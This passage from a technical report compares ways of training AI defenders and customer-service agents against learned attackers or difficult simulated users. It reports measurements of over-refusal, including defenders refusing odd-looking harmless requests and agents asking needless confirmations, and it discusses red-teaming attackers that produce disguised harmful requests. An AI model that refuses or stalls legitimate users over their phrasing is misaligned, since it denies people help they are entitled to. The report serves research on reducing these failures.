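All six defenders became much safer, but all six helped less often with harmless requests. Five of them lost between 1 and 6 points, while Paulus and colleagues' Llama model lost 29. Other tests did not show this drop. The same Llama model became slightly more willing to answer short harmless questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a Linux process, and its score on a test of general usefulness rose from 33.6 to 41.0. An agent can therefore look more helpful on average while turning away one group of legitimate users.

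Wen and colleagues also trained defenders in simpler ways. General helpfulness here is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on ordinary instructions.

| Training of the 7B Qwen defender | Unsafe answers to disguised requests | Help with odd-looking harmless requests | Help with short alarming questions | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Fixed, plainly worded requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
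| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Attacker that also learns | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Refusals were worst in the defender trained without an attacker. It answered nearly every short question but refused half of the odd-looking harmless requests, probably because it had learned to treat odd phrasing as a sign of harm. Training on strange but legitimate requests can therefore make a model less likely to refuse them.

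The defender trained with a learning attacker was more helpful than the one trained with a frozen attacker, but it also gave more unsafe answers, so part of its helpfulness may be leniency. Paulus and colleagues found that freezing the attacker did not change general usefulness. The benefit also seems to shrink with a larger model. The general helpfulness score of Wen and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter Qwen defender fell from 38.1% to 31.0% after the full training.

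These results apply only partly to difficult customers. In safety training, refusing is correct for a large share of requests, so a model that refuses too readily still earns substantial reward. In most customer-service tasks, a refusal leaves the database wrong and earns nothing. Needless refusals should therefore be rarer after training with legitimate users, except where the company's policy often requires the agent to say no. Needless confirmation is a greater risk, because the usual reward doesn't penalize it. The more general lesson probably still applies. If only difficult users write in a certain way during training, the agent may treat every real customer who writes that way as difficult.

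### Mixing in ordinary users

The simplest remedy is to keep ordinary users in the training set, but it doesn't work reliably. On tau2-bench, Bao and colleagues' mixed schedules brought the 4-billion-parameter agent back to within 3 points of the agent trained only on full replies. But on ToolWOZ they lowered the 2-billion-parameter agent's score by 9 to 11 points.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* had better results with an agent trained on a mixture of default and Persona Policies customers. When tested with the default customer, this agent completed 75.0% of retail tasks, compared with 67.5% for an agent trained only on default customers. Both completed 65.0% of airline tasks. The retail gain is only three tasks out of 40, but performance didn't drop in either domain. These agents learned by imitating successful conversations, which may be safer for ordinary customers than letting an agent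 discover its own tactics against difficult ones.

The safety studies by Liu and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Both kept that ratio fixed in their main experiments, so their results don't show whether a different ratio would have prevented the remaining refusals.

### Rewarding helpfulness separately

Designers can also reward the agent directly for serving ordinary users well. For harmless requests, Paulus and colleagues have a judge compare two answers and pick the more compliant one. Their Llama defender still lost 29 points on odd-looking requests, so such a reward can still be too weak.

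Liu and colleagues instead added supervised training on 30,000 examples of helpful answers. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adversarial training alone had cut the general helpfulness score from 36.9% to 21.0%. The extra examples raised the score to 38.1%, but the rate of unsafe answers to disguised requests also rose, from 27.2% to 37.2%.

The attacker may not have caused that fall in helpfulness. A version of the model that didn't write private reasoning before its answers scored 37.7% without any of the extra examples. The required reasoning format is the more likely cause, and Wen and colleagues also found that it harmed general ability. With Llama, though, leaving out the reasoning lowered the rate of help with odd-looking harmless requests to 52.8%. To measure how much training with difficult users reduces helpfulness, researchers therefore have to keep the rest of the training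 recipe constant.

A helpfulness reward for a customer-service agent could include a small penalty for each turn. If success earns 1 and each turn subtracts 0.01, an extra question increases the expected reward only when it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. But a flat penalty would also encourage the agent to skip confirmation before an irreversible action. Penalizing the agent only for asking again about something the customer has already settled would avoid that.

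### Weighting users by how common they are

Developers may want many difficult users in training because an agent that nearly always succeeds with ordinary ones learns little from them. They can still make the reward reflect real customers by multiplying each group's contribution to the update by

share among real customers / share in training.

Suppose difficult customers are 10% of the real population and 50% of the training conversations. Groups with difficult customers get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and groups with ordinary customers get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The training objective is then the average over real customers, so the one-in-seven calculation favours the right agent. The weights also make updates noisier. If all conversations are equally noisy, 1,000 weighted conversations carry about as much information as 610 equally weighted ones.

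None of the experiments above tested this weighting. A simpler version leaves training unchanged, tests each saved agent separately with ordinary and difficult users, and picks the one with the best average score, weighted by the real proportions of those users. Either way, developers have to know the proportions, at least well enough to tell which side of the threshold they are on.

### The computing cost

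A search for difficult users can take more than half as many conversations as training a small agent. One of Bao and colleagues' tau2-bench runs used about 5,100 conversations over 80 steps, with eight tasks per step and eight attempts per task. The Persona Policies search uses up to about two thirds as many, but developers need to run it only once per domain. StressSim would need 1,600 for the same 80 training tasks, and another 1,600 for each new search. Testing with a variety of users also takes more conversations. With ten customers per task, a retail evaluation takes 400 conversations instead of 40.

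Liu and colleagues report that training both the attacker and the defender took 44 to 48% longer than training only the defender on fixed requests, but needed no extra memory because one model played both roles. Paulus and colleagues trained two models on 16 Nvidia H200 chips for up to 48 hours, for a total of at most 768 chip-hours per run. Co-training a user simulator would probably take more compute per example, because a customer-service conversation has many turns and these safety exchanges have only one.

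*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest case, an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Training a user simulator on that scale for a single agent would roughly double the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. OpenAI can spread this computation across several models, because the finished attacker both produces training examples for new models and tests them. A user simulator would be equally reusable only if it stayed difficult for agents it hadn't trained with.
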